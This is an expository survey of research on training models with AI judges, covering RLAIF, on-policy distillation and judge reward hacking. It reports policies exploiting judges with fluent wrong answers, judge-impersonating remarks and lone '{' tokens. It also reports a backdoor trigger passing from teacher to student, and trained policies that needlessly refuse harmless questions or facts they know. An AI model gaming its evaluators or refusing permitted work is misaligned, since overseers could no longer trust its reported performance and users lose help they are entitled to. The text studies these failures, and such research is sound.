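*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared imitation and judgement for a model that answers questions about images. Twelve models, including GPT-4V, wrote answers to about 82,000 instructions, with at least four answers per instruction. GPT-4V rated the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. Its preferences agreed with people's 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with one another. The policy, Qwen-VL-Chat, then learned from the ratings through DPO, while other copies served as controls.

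| Training | MME perception score | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1439.1 | 45.7 |
| Imitating GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 50.7 |
| DPO on GPT-4V's ratings | 1539.6 | 49.9 |
| DPO, always preferring GPT-4V's answer | 1210.0 | 45.9 |

Imitation did better on these two benchmarks but lowered the scores on two harder tests of reasoning, MathVista and MMMU. Training on the ratings improved the scores on every benchmark. The last control shows that the ratings contained more than a preference for GPT-4V's writing, because a policy trained to always prefer that writing gave detailed answers even when the test required a set format. The comparison still doesn't fully separate the two methods, because GPT-4V also rated its own answers and gave them the highest average scores.

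Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, used only answers that the policy had written. A language model split each answer into claims, and a vision model judged each claim with a yes or no. Answers with fewer rejected claims became the preferred ones for DPO. The researchers repeated this four times, with fresh answers from the latest policy. The table shows the share of responses with hallucinations, as measured by an object-recognition benchmark and by human checkers.

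| Model | Invented objects | Any hallucination, human check |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B, before training | 54.5% | 67.1% |
| The same model after training | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| Its judge, LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 12.6% | 53.4% |
| OmniLMM, 12B, before training | 19.4% | 52.7% |
| The same model after training on its own judgements | 4.5% | 35.6% |

The trained seven-billion-parameter model hallucinated less often than its judge, whereas a perfect copy of the judge would have hallucinated as often as the judge. Training on judgements can improve on copying because a model may recognise a false claim that it would have written itself. The trained model was still weaker than its judge in general ability, scoring 35.4 on MMStar, a broad benchmark, against the judge's 51.6. Hallucination rates also don't penalise omissions. Yu and colleagues didn't train a model to imitate the judge.

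One experiment replaced the preferred answers in a dataset with higher-quality, human-written ones. After training, 25.7% of responses contained invented objects, compared with 10.1% when the original answers were used. The proposed explanation is that two answers from the same policy have the same style, so they differ mainly in accuracy, and that is what the policy learns. With an outside answer, the policy can learn superficial differences instead.

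This seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues, who found that pairs worked better when they included a teacher's answer. Their policies had barely learned to follow instructions, so they had more to gain from a teacher's general way of answering. LLaVA 1.5 could already follow instructions, and its main problem was making things up.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation combines the two approaches. The policy writes a response, as in reinforcement learning. The teacher then reads it and, at each token, supplies the probability that it would have written the same token at that point. The reward for token $y_t$, given everything before it, is

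$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability and $\pi$ the policy's. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, the reward is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the policy does, and negative otherwise.

Suppose a captioner has written "beside the laptop is a" and gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 as the next word. The image contains no cat, so the teacher gives "cat" only 0.05. If the captioner writes "cat", the reward is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. The only other option is "mug", which the teacher gives the remaining 0.95. The table shows what happens as training makes "cat" rarer.

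| Policy's probability of "cat" | Reward for "cat" | Reward for "mug" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −2.30 | +0.64 | −0.83 |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | +1.61 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

The average peaks at zero, where the policy's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the policy avoids the cat even more than the teacher does, its reward falls again. This holds for any number of tokens, because the average reward is the KL divergence from the teacher with a minus sign:

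$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi(y)} = -\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T) \le 0$$

Here, the reward for a token shrinks as the policy uses it more, so no trick can raise the average reward without limit. An ordinary judge would keep giving the same trick 8 out of 10 however often the policy repeated it. The shrinking reward also makes the teacher itself the best attainable policy, so training can't reward the policy for being more accurate than the teacher, whereas the judgements in RLAIF-V did.

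A close copy can also inherit the teacher's faults. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a teacher deliberately trained to behave harmfully when a trigger appeared in the prompt. When a clean policy learned from this teacher on prompts that included the trigger, it acquired the same hidden behaviour, while becoming better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger.

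A policy too small to match the teacher everywhere has to compromise. *Muted Distillation* (2026) notes that a reward based on the teacher's judgements penalises the policy for writing what the teacher wouldn't, but not for dropping some of the alternatives the teacher would use. The policy can therefore settle on one good way of answering, whereas training on the teacher's own texts penalises it for missing any of the others.

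The method also needs the teacher's exact probabilities for the policy's tokens, whereas an ordinary judge only has to return a verdict. A developer can get these probabilities from a model with public weights.

### What it costs and how well it works

In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reported that the method needed far less computation than imitation or reinforcement learning for mathematics. An eight-billion-parameter policy first imitated 400,000 worked solutions and reached 60% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. By extrapolation, imitation alone would have needed about two million prompts. On-policy distillation used about one-ninth of the computation that imitation would have needed if the worked solutions already existed, and about one-thirtieth if the teacher had to write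 them.

Thinking Machines Lab based the experiment on earlier results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which started both methods from the same kind of imitation-trained model.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

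The method is efficient because every token gets its own reward, whereas basic GRPO gives a whole response a single advantage. In one example, a policy treated a riddle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher gave the largest penalties to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what came before.

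However, these figures don't show that distillation beats a model judge, because the alternative here was a verifiable reward, with a program checking the competition answers. The comparison also leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. In a further test, distillation reproduced the result of a reinforcement learning run with 50 to 100 times less computation, but the teacher was the model that this run had produced.

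### When the teacher's scores mislead

Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable", meaning that a low divergence always corresponds to behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found that the reward can still reinforce bad text. They treat the teacher as a judge and examine how reliable it is on the policy's outputs.

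In a successful run, the policy's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. But the starting policy could already solve every one of the problems the trained policy solved, at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. Distillation made good answers more frequent, as a judge's reward does. Cui and colleagues cite evidence that imitating a teacher's written solutions can extend the range of problems a model solves. This supports the explanation from the simulated choice among 100 answers, that examples help most when the policy can't find good answers by itself.

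In another run, a four-billion-parameter teacher scored the outputs of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with no instruction training. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of the policy's responses reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own responses reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive. The training curves looked as smooth as in the successful run, but the problem was visible before training, when the teacher gave its highest average scores to the policy's longest and most repetitive responses.

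A likely reason is that each token's reward depends only on that token and the text before it. After a sentence has been repeated several times, another repetition is the most probable continuation, so even a good teacher will predict it. Suppose the first 500 tokens of a response have an average reward of −0.2, and the policy then repeats itself for 7,500 tokens with rewards near zero. The average for the whole response rises to about −0.01, although the teacher would almost never have started the loop. The proof that the teacher is the best policy still holds, but a policy can get close to the maximum average without writing anything like the teacher's responses.

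Training with larger teachers, of 8 and 30 billion parameters, failed in a similar way. Changing the outputs available for scoring helped. With the original teacher, excluding responses that hit the length limit raised average accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a policy that had first learned by imitation prevented the collapse. Accuracy then reached 16.4%, partly because that policy was better to begin with.

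## Experiments where the right answer is known but hidden from the judge

Problems with known answers let researchers check what a policy has learned from a judge's reward. They train the policy on, say, school mathematics, using only the judge's scores as the reward, and never show the judge the answer key. They grade the policy's answers against the key, so the result doesn't depend on a human rater's taste or a second model's bias.

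The drawback is that such tasks don't need a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that anyone who had the true answers would train on them instead. Judges may also do better or worse on captions than these experiments suggest, because a caption can be mostly right, while a sum is either right or wrong.

### School mathematics with a separate judge

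Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Both policies had first been trained to imitate 2,000 worked solutions, after which they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Wang tested 12 pairings of these policies with eight judges. One judge was smaller than its policy, and the rest were between one and 16 times as large. The judge was shown the problem and the policy's solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable the judge made "Yes" than "No".

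Wang described each judge's starting quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The depth of hacking measures how far the false-positive rate moved from its starting value $F_0$ towards 100%:

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

Here $F$ is the rate over training steps 101 to 150. The table covers the smaller policy. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of that policy's wrong answers at first and 47% later, so the depth was 0.31/0.84, or 0.37.

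| Judge | AUC at the start | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Accuracy, start to step 150 | Depth of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 60% to 88% | 33% to 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 60% to 91% | 33% to 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.829 | 59% to 94% | 33% to 21% | 0.85 |
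| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.759 | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% | 0.99 |

Acceptance by the judge rose in every pairing where Wang recorded it. Averaged over repeated runs, accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points at any checkpoint, which is little more than one standard error on 200 problems (about 3.4 points). Accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges.

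The exploits were ordinary mistakes in fluent prose. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored this solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it. Of 220 sampled answers that the judge accepted but the answer check marked wrong, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. Padding doesn't explain why the judge accepted wrong answers, since they were usually shorter than the answers it rejected.

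To find out whether the policies could have improved at all, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems. The smaller one gained 2.2, too little to distinguish from chance, so its flat accuracy isn't evidence against the judges. The harm from the weaker judges is much clearer than the difference between the best judge and the true answers. Under that judge, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the larger policy's accuracy peaked 3.4 points above its start, and a two-point difference is well within the uncertainty of such small tests.

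Accuracy on the answers sampled during training overstated the policy's progress. With the smaller policy and the largest Qwen judge, that accuracy rose from 23% to 47%. The sampled answers involve random word choices, while the held-out test always took the policy's most probable next word. Training mostly made the random samples more like the policy's most probable answer. After 50 steps with the three-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's sampled answers had improved by 23 points and its most probable answers by only 3.5, which could be chance. Training on the true answers produced the same early pattern.

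### Whether the judge's quality or its lead matters

Across the 12 pairings, the depth of hacking had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC, so judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start tended to end up with fewer extra false positives. The 95% interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, and would be wider if it allowed for the pairings sharing judges and policies. Within each model family, the larger judge was also hacked less. Across families, size was a poor predictor, with judges of seven or eight billion parameters ending at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. AUC doesn't fully explain the results either, since the three-billion-parameter Qwen judge ended at 0.82 and the eight-billion-parameter Llama judge at 0.67, despite starting with almost the same AUC.

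A competing explanation is that reward hacking depends on the judge's lead over the policy. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If so, a judge that is safe today becomes less safe as the policy improves, whereas it could stay in use if its own quality is what protects it.

Wang measured the lead by putting the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy on the same logarithmic scale and subtracting:

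$$\text{lead} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

Before most of the runs, Wang picked two pairs of pairings in which the lead and the judge's quality point in opposite directions.

| Pair | Policy | Qwen judge | AUC | Lead | Steps until depth reached 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B | 3B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 |
| First | 1.5B | 7B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 |
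| Second | 0.5B | 1.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 |
| Second | 1.5B | 3B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 |

In both comparisons, the pairing with the larger lead failed sooner, by a factor of 3.5 in the first. It should have lasted longer if a larger lead protected the judge.

The twelve pairings still can't settle the dispute, because they include only two policies. The lead is the judge's AUC, on a different scale, minus a number that depends only on the policy, so for a given policy the lead and AUC rank the judges identically. Only comparisons between the two policies can separate the explanations, and the policies differ in other ways too. The smaller one starts with 67% of its answers wrong and the larger with 39%, so there are more mistakes for training to reinforce in the smaller one.

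No judge was clearly weaker than its policy either. The only smaller judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 58.5% of the problems, close to the policy's 61%. Hacking reached a depth of 0.98 with this judge, but it had already reached 0.97 with a judge the same size as the policy, so there was almost no room for an increase.

Kenton and colleagues trained a policy against a weaker judge on harder, competition-style mathematics. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level, rose to 72.6%, and then got worse while its reward kept rising. Later, nearly all its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or another participant. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. So a policy that has the ability to improve can overtake its judge before it starts to exploit the judge. Weakening the judge made the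 hacking start sooner, but it reduced both the judge's quality and its lead over the policy, so either could be the cause.

Both models probably matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that do see the correct answer but still accept some nonsense, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". They used fine-tuning to make a policy produce 14 such patterns at different rates, then trained it on the judges' verdicts. Before training, they calculated each pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it should earn in a step of 256 answers:

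$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times p \times F$$

where $p$ is how often the policy writes the pattern and $F$ how often the judge accepts it. A pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% and passes 90% of the time earns only 0.7. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy exploited a pattern, the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six.

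Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, as the way GRPO calculates advantages would suggest. If one answer in a group of eight earns a reward, its advantage is about 2.5, but if six do, each gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, an accepted trick is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so it gets the larger advantage. However, before the fine-tuning, the policy wrote such patterns only 19 times in about 175,000 answers, and runs without them showed no exploitation. The experiment therefore predicts which flaw will spread once a policy produces several, but not how often ordinary policies find one.

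A good AUC on ordinary answers also doesn't guarantee that a judge will handle strange ones well. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to compare answers with a reference. It became more accurate on a fixed test, but a policy hacked it during training, which hadn't happened with the original judge. When Lyu and colleagues tested both, the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. Wang therefore limits the finding about AUC to judges without special training.

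### A policy that judges itself

In Zhou's main experiment, the policy judged its own answers. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions, marked them without a reference answer, and was trained with DPO to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning by turning off its thinking mode and requiring a fixed data format, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers for training to exploit.

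On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. In a control run that rewarded the true answers, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's approval stayed in line with it, so the inflated pass rate came from the judge's reward rather than from DPO. Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had not been used in the training.

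| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

The policy had never received a reward from the other judges, so it can't have adapted to their quirks specifically. Rewarding it only when all three families accepted an answer made the problem worse. The share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used to compute the reward, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

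Exploits don't always transfer this well. Wang showed a small Llama model the wrong answers that had passed the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The Llama model accepted them at barely a higher rate than it had accepted the policies' wrong answers at the start of training. Its acceptance rate was somewhat higher for wrong answers that had passed the larger Qwen judges. Perhaps an answer has to be more generally convincing to get past a stronger judge.

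Much of the size of Zhou's effect comes from preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the same model could reason first, it was right about 84% of the time on a related set of questions, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 9 points, in a single run. Even low accuracy did not always lead to hacking. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed clear hacking and two showed none.

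### Making the judge commit first

Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers when told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer when in doubt. Zhou then made it commit to its own answer before comparing, with the policy's answer still visible. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer accepted in a test of 128 problems. The same change lowered a Llama judge's false-positive rate to 3.5%.

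The change worked so well partly because these problems were easy for the judge. It solved 93% of them on its own, while the policy, which was the same model with its reasoning suppressed, solved about a fifth. With a judge this accurate, rewarding only answers that match its own is close to training on an answer key.

Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over two rounds and three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy barely changed, so the reward prevented hacking, but the policy learned little in this short training.

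Having a judge commit to its own solution first can backfire when the judge can't do the task. In a test without any training, judges picked programs from 16 attempts at each of 120 coding problems, and Zhou measured how far the judges' approval of their picks exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. Committing first reduced this excess from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

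### What carries over to new questions

Training with a much stronger judge might transfer some of the judge's knowledge to the policy. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this in 814 runs with two policies, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion. The policies answered factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering raised the expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions and a KL penalty, and the test questions were new.

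The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works. The score is 100 times the reward the policy would have received from a judge with access to the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Score on new questions | Capitals of former states it knew but refused to give |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 80.7 | not applicable |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
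| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, shown the correct answer | 85.9 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, usual threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict threshold | 69.0 | 98% |
| The policy's own earlier answers | 82.9 | 11% |

Rewards from Claude Sonnet 5.5, by far the strongest judge, worked about as well as rewards from the answer key, which Sonnet did not see. This is one of the most favourable results for a strong judge, but the questions had short factual answers that Sonnet could often check from memory. The policy still learned hardly any of what Sonnet knew. Yue and Vance compared Sonnet's reward with one that used no outside knowledge. For that reward, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and treated the most common answer as correct if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Training with a judge that knew the answers corrected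 only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training with this reward.

This is unsurprising for separate facts, because learning one country's capital doesn't teach the policy another's. The policy's own confidence was also enough to teach it when not to answer. Averaged over both policies and three question sets, training on the policy's own votes came within 0.2 points of training on the answer key. Describing a photograph draws more on general skills, so a judge's corrections might carry over better there.

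The 98% in the table came from a handful of mistaken rejections. At its usual threshold, the Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, and the policies trained with it learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers. The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the new threshold was above 98%. The policy correctly answered 12 of the training questions about capitals of former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy refused to name nearly all of the 187 other capitals of former states that it had been able to name before, but it still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

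Editing the verdicts on those 12 answers confirmed the cause. This test used a less strict grader that copied the judge's other rejections. Refusals rose from 5% when the grader accepted all 12 answers to 90% when it rejected them all. A majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, didn't help because they rejected the same answers. The damage was also hard to notice, because a policy trained with equally frequent random rejections had similar overall accuracy and refused about as often.

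When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the effect was mostly limited to that question, but the form of rewarded answers carried over to other questions. In all eight runs, a grader that rewarded long answers made the trained model's answers to new questions longer. This may be why the false positives in mathematics were so harmful, since a model can use a confident style of working on any problem but can reuse a wrong capital city on only one question.

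### Answering or refusing questions about images

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, applied a looser version of the design to images. Their policies, Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. The three main rewards were programs, not model judges:

- The first used each question's risk label and a list of refusal phrases. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while for a harmless question answering earned 1.5 and refusing lost 1.5.
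- The second reduced these amounts and added credit for using words from a reference answer.
- The third also gave credit for naming things visible in the image, and penalised words found neither in the reference answer nor in a list of the image's contents.

Under the first reward, a policy gains on average by refusing any question that has more than a one-in-three chance of being risky. A policy that cannot reliably tell risky questions from harmless ones therefore gains by refusing many harmless ones. The table shows the share of the trained policies' answers that a 235-billion-parameter model, given the reference answer and risk label, classed as reward hacking. Needless refusals and generic replies were typical cases.

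| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Plus words from the reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Plus words for visible things | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger policies hacked less, but even the best combination left hacking on 38 of the 320 test questions (11.9%). When the test and training sets included questions with unclear risk, the figure was 15.8%. Average quality under the best combination rose by only 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, and 26.4% of the answers scored lower than the starting policy's. A word-matching program supplied the reward, so the 11.9% doesn't estimate how often policies exploit model judges. The figure also counts faults the policy may have had before reinforcement learning.

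Yao and colleagues trained with a model judge only on chart questions. Using its verdicts on whether answers were based on the image lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Word matching did slight harm, and they conclude from the contrast that checking visual evidence helps only if the checker is reliable. But the two checkers were used on different tasks, so the comparison can't show that reliability made the difference. The same 235-billion-parameter model gave the training verdicts and counted the hacking afterwards, so any flaw it couldn't recognise would have been rewarded in training and missed in the test.

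## Experiments on open-ended tasks, checked by a stronger judge

A short story or a piece of medical advice has no answer key, so researchers usually use a second, stronger judge as the reference. This judge scores the policy's outputs at intervals without influencing training. If both judges' scores rise, the policy seems to be improving. If the training judge's score rises while the reference judge's score falls, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training judge.

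The method relies on changes in the scores because neither judge's absolute scores can be trusted. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which uses judges from different model families, points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down and can't make two curves diverge. This holds for a judge that always scores half a point too high, but not for one that favours long answers, because its bias grows if training makes the answers longer.

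In some of these experiments, the reference judge also labels the data used to train the smaller judges. True quality then means whatever the reference judge prefers, so the comparison is clean but can't reveal the reference judge's own mistakes. In other experiments, the reference judge plays no part in training the smaller judges, as might be the case for a developer with a cheap judge and an expensive one.

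### How the reference score rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI ran the experiment that later studies copied. Their reference judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each smaller model then served as the judge for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

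They optimised against the judge in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone and simply keeps whichever of $n$ answers the judge scores highest. Either way, the reference reward rose, peaked and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

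A larger $\alpha$ makes the reward climb faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it start falling sooner. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the reward is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain falls back to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was almost the same for every judge, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the judges got larger. A modest improvement in the judge can therefore allow much more training before quality starts to fall. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the reference reward peaks at 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20. If a larger judge lowers $\beta$ to 0.3, the peak is 3.1, at a KL divergence of 106.

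Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The amount of training data mattered as well as the judge's size. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The policy's size mattered less, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The larger policy, with six billion parameters, gained less from training than the smaller one, but its reference reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

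Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, a judge may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of its examples, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the judge can't by itself explain the fall because, as in the theory of light-tailed errors, noise that is independent of quality only dilutes the gains. If quality and noise are both normally distributed and noise makes up half the variance of the scores, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average.

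*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods such as DPO. When quality was measured by GPT-4 win rates, the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that much of this work takes the judge as given, without examining how far the outputs in the judge's training data were from the starting policy. A judge trained on more varied outputs might stay accurate for longer.

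Gao and colleagues also warned against extrapolating their curves, because their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge and the trends might not hold for policies that could.

### Judges larger than the policy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied the design to creative writing, using Qwen3 models throughout. They trained a reference judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They then used its verdicts to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. During training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, one of these smaller judges compared them in both orders, and DPO reinforced the winner.

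The reference judge compared stories from different stages and runs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A rating lead of $D$ points corresponds to a win probability of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A policy with 4 billion parameters, trained with a judge of the same size that gave only a verdict, reached a rating of 1,467, averaged over the five best checkpoints. Using an 8-billion-parameter judge raised this to 1,513, and a 14-billion one raised it to 1,630. The gap between the lowest and highest of these ratings corresponds to winning 72% of comparisons. Doubling the policy's size while keeping the 4-billion judge gave 1,645, so in this experiment moving to the 14-billion judge helped almost as much as doubling the policy. When the judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, the 8-billion judge led to a slightly higher rating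 than the 14-billion one, at 1,488 against 1,437.

Image generation shows a similar benefit. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained judges of 1 to 26 billion parameters for image and video generators at ByteDance. The judge compares a new image with a reference image and answers whether the new one is better. The reward is the probability it gives to "yes". Human evaluators, rather than a stronger judge, then checked whether the trained generators' images showed the main elements of 240 prompts. The table gives the generators' scores out of 100, along with the judges' accuracy on image pairs like those in their training data and on pairs from public benchmarks.

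| Judge | Accuracy, familiar pairs | Accuracy, public benchmarks | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that a larger judge helps, because the people who scored the images played no part in the reward. But it covers only how well an image matches its prompt, and an image can match its prompt and still look worse. The benefit also depended on the generator. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter judge with the largest one raised Seedream's score by 3.2 points, but raised the score of a version about a fifth its size by only 1.8.

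Wu and colleagues conclude that a judge's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs predicts the results better than its accuracy on familiar ones. Their figures support this for only one generator, Seedream. Across the five judges, Seedream's scores have a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on the unfamiliar pairs, which come from public benchmarks, and 0.82 with accuracy on the familiar pairs. For FLUX, the correlations are 0.75 and 0.88 respectively. Five judges are too few to settle which accuracy is the better predictor.

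They also claim that large judges resist reward hacking. Their evidence is that rewards stayed more varied late in training. A narrow spread can be a warning sign, because a generator that has found one trick for getting high rewards will use it everywhere. But a wide spread only shows that the judge still rates some images above others. The human scores are much stronger evidence that the highly rated images are better.

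### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues trained two versions of each size of judge. Direct judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning to give a verdict immediately. Reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and were trained using GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge more often than the direct judge did on a fixed set of human-written stories, but it usually did worse as a source of reward. The table shows how far ahead the direct judge's policy was at its peak, according to the reference judge.

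| Policy | Judge | Lead of the direct judge's policy (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
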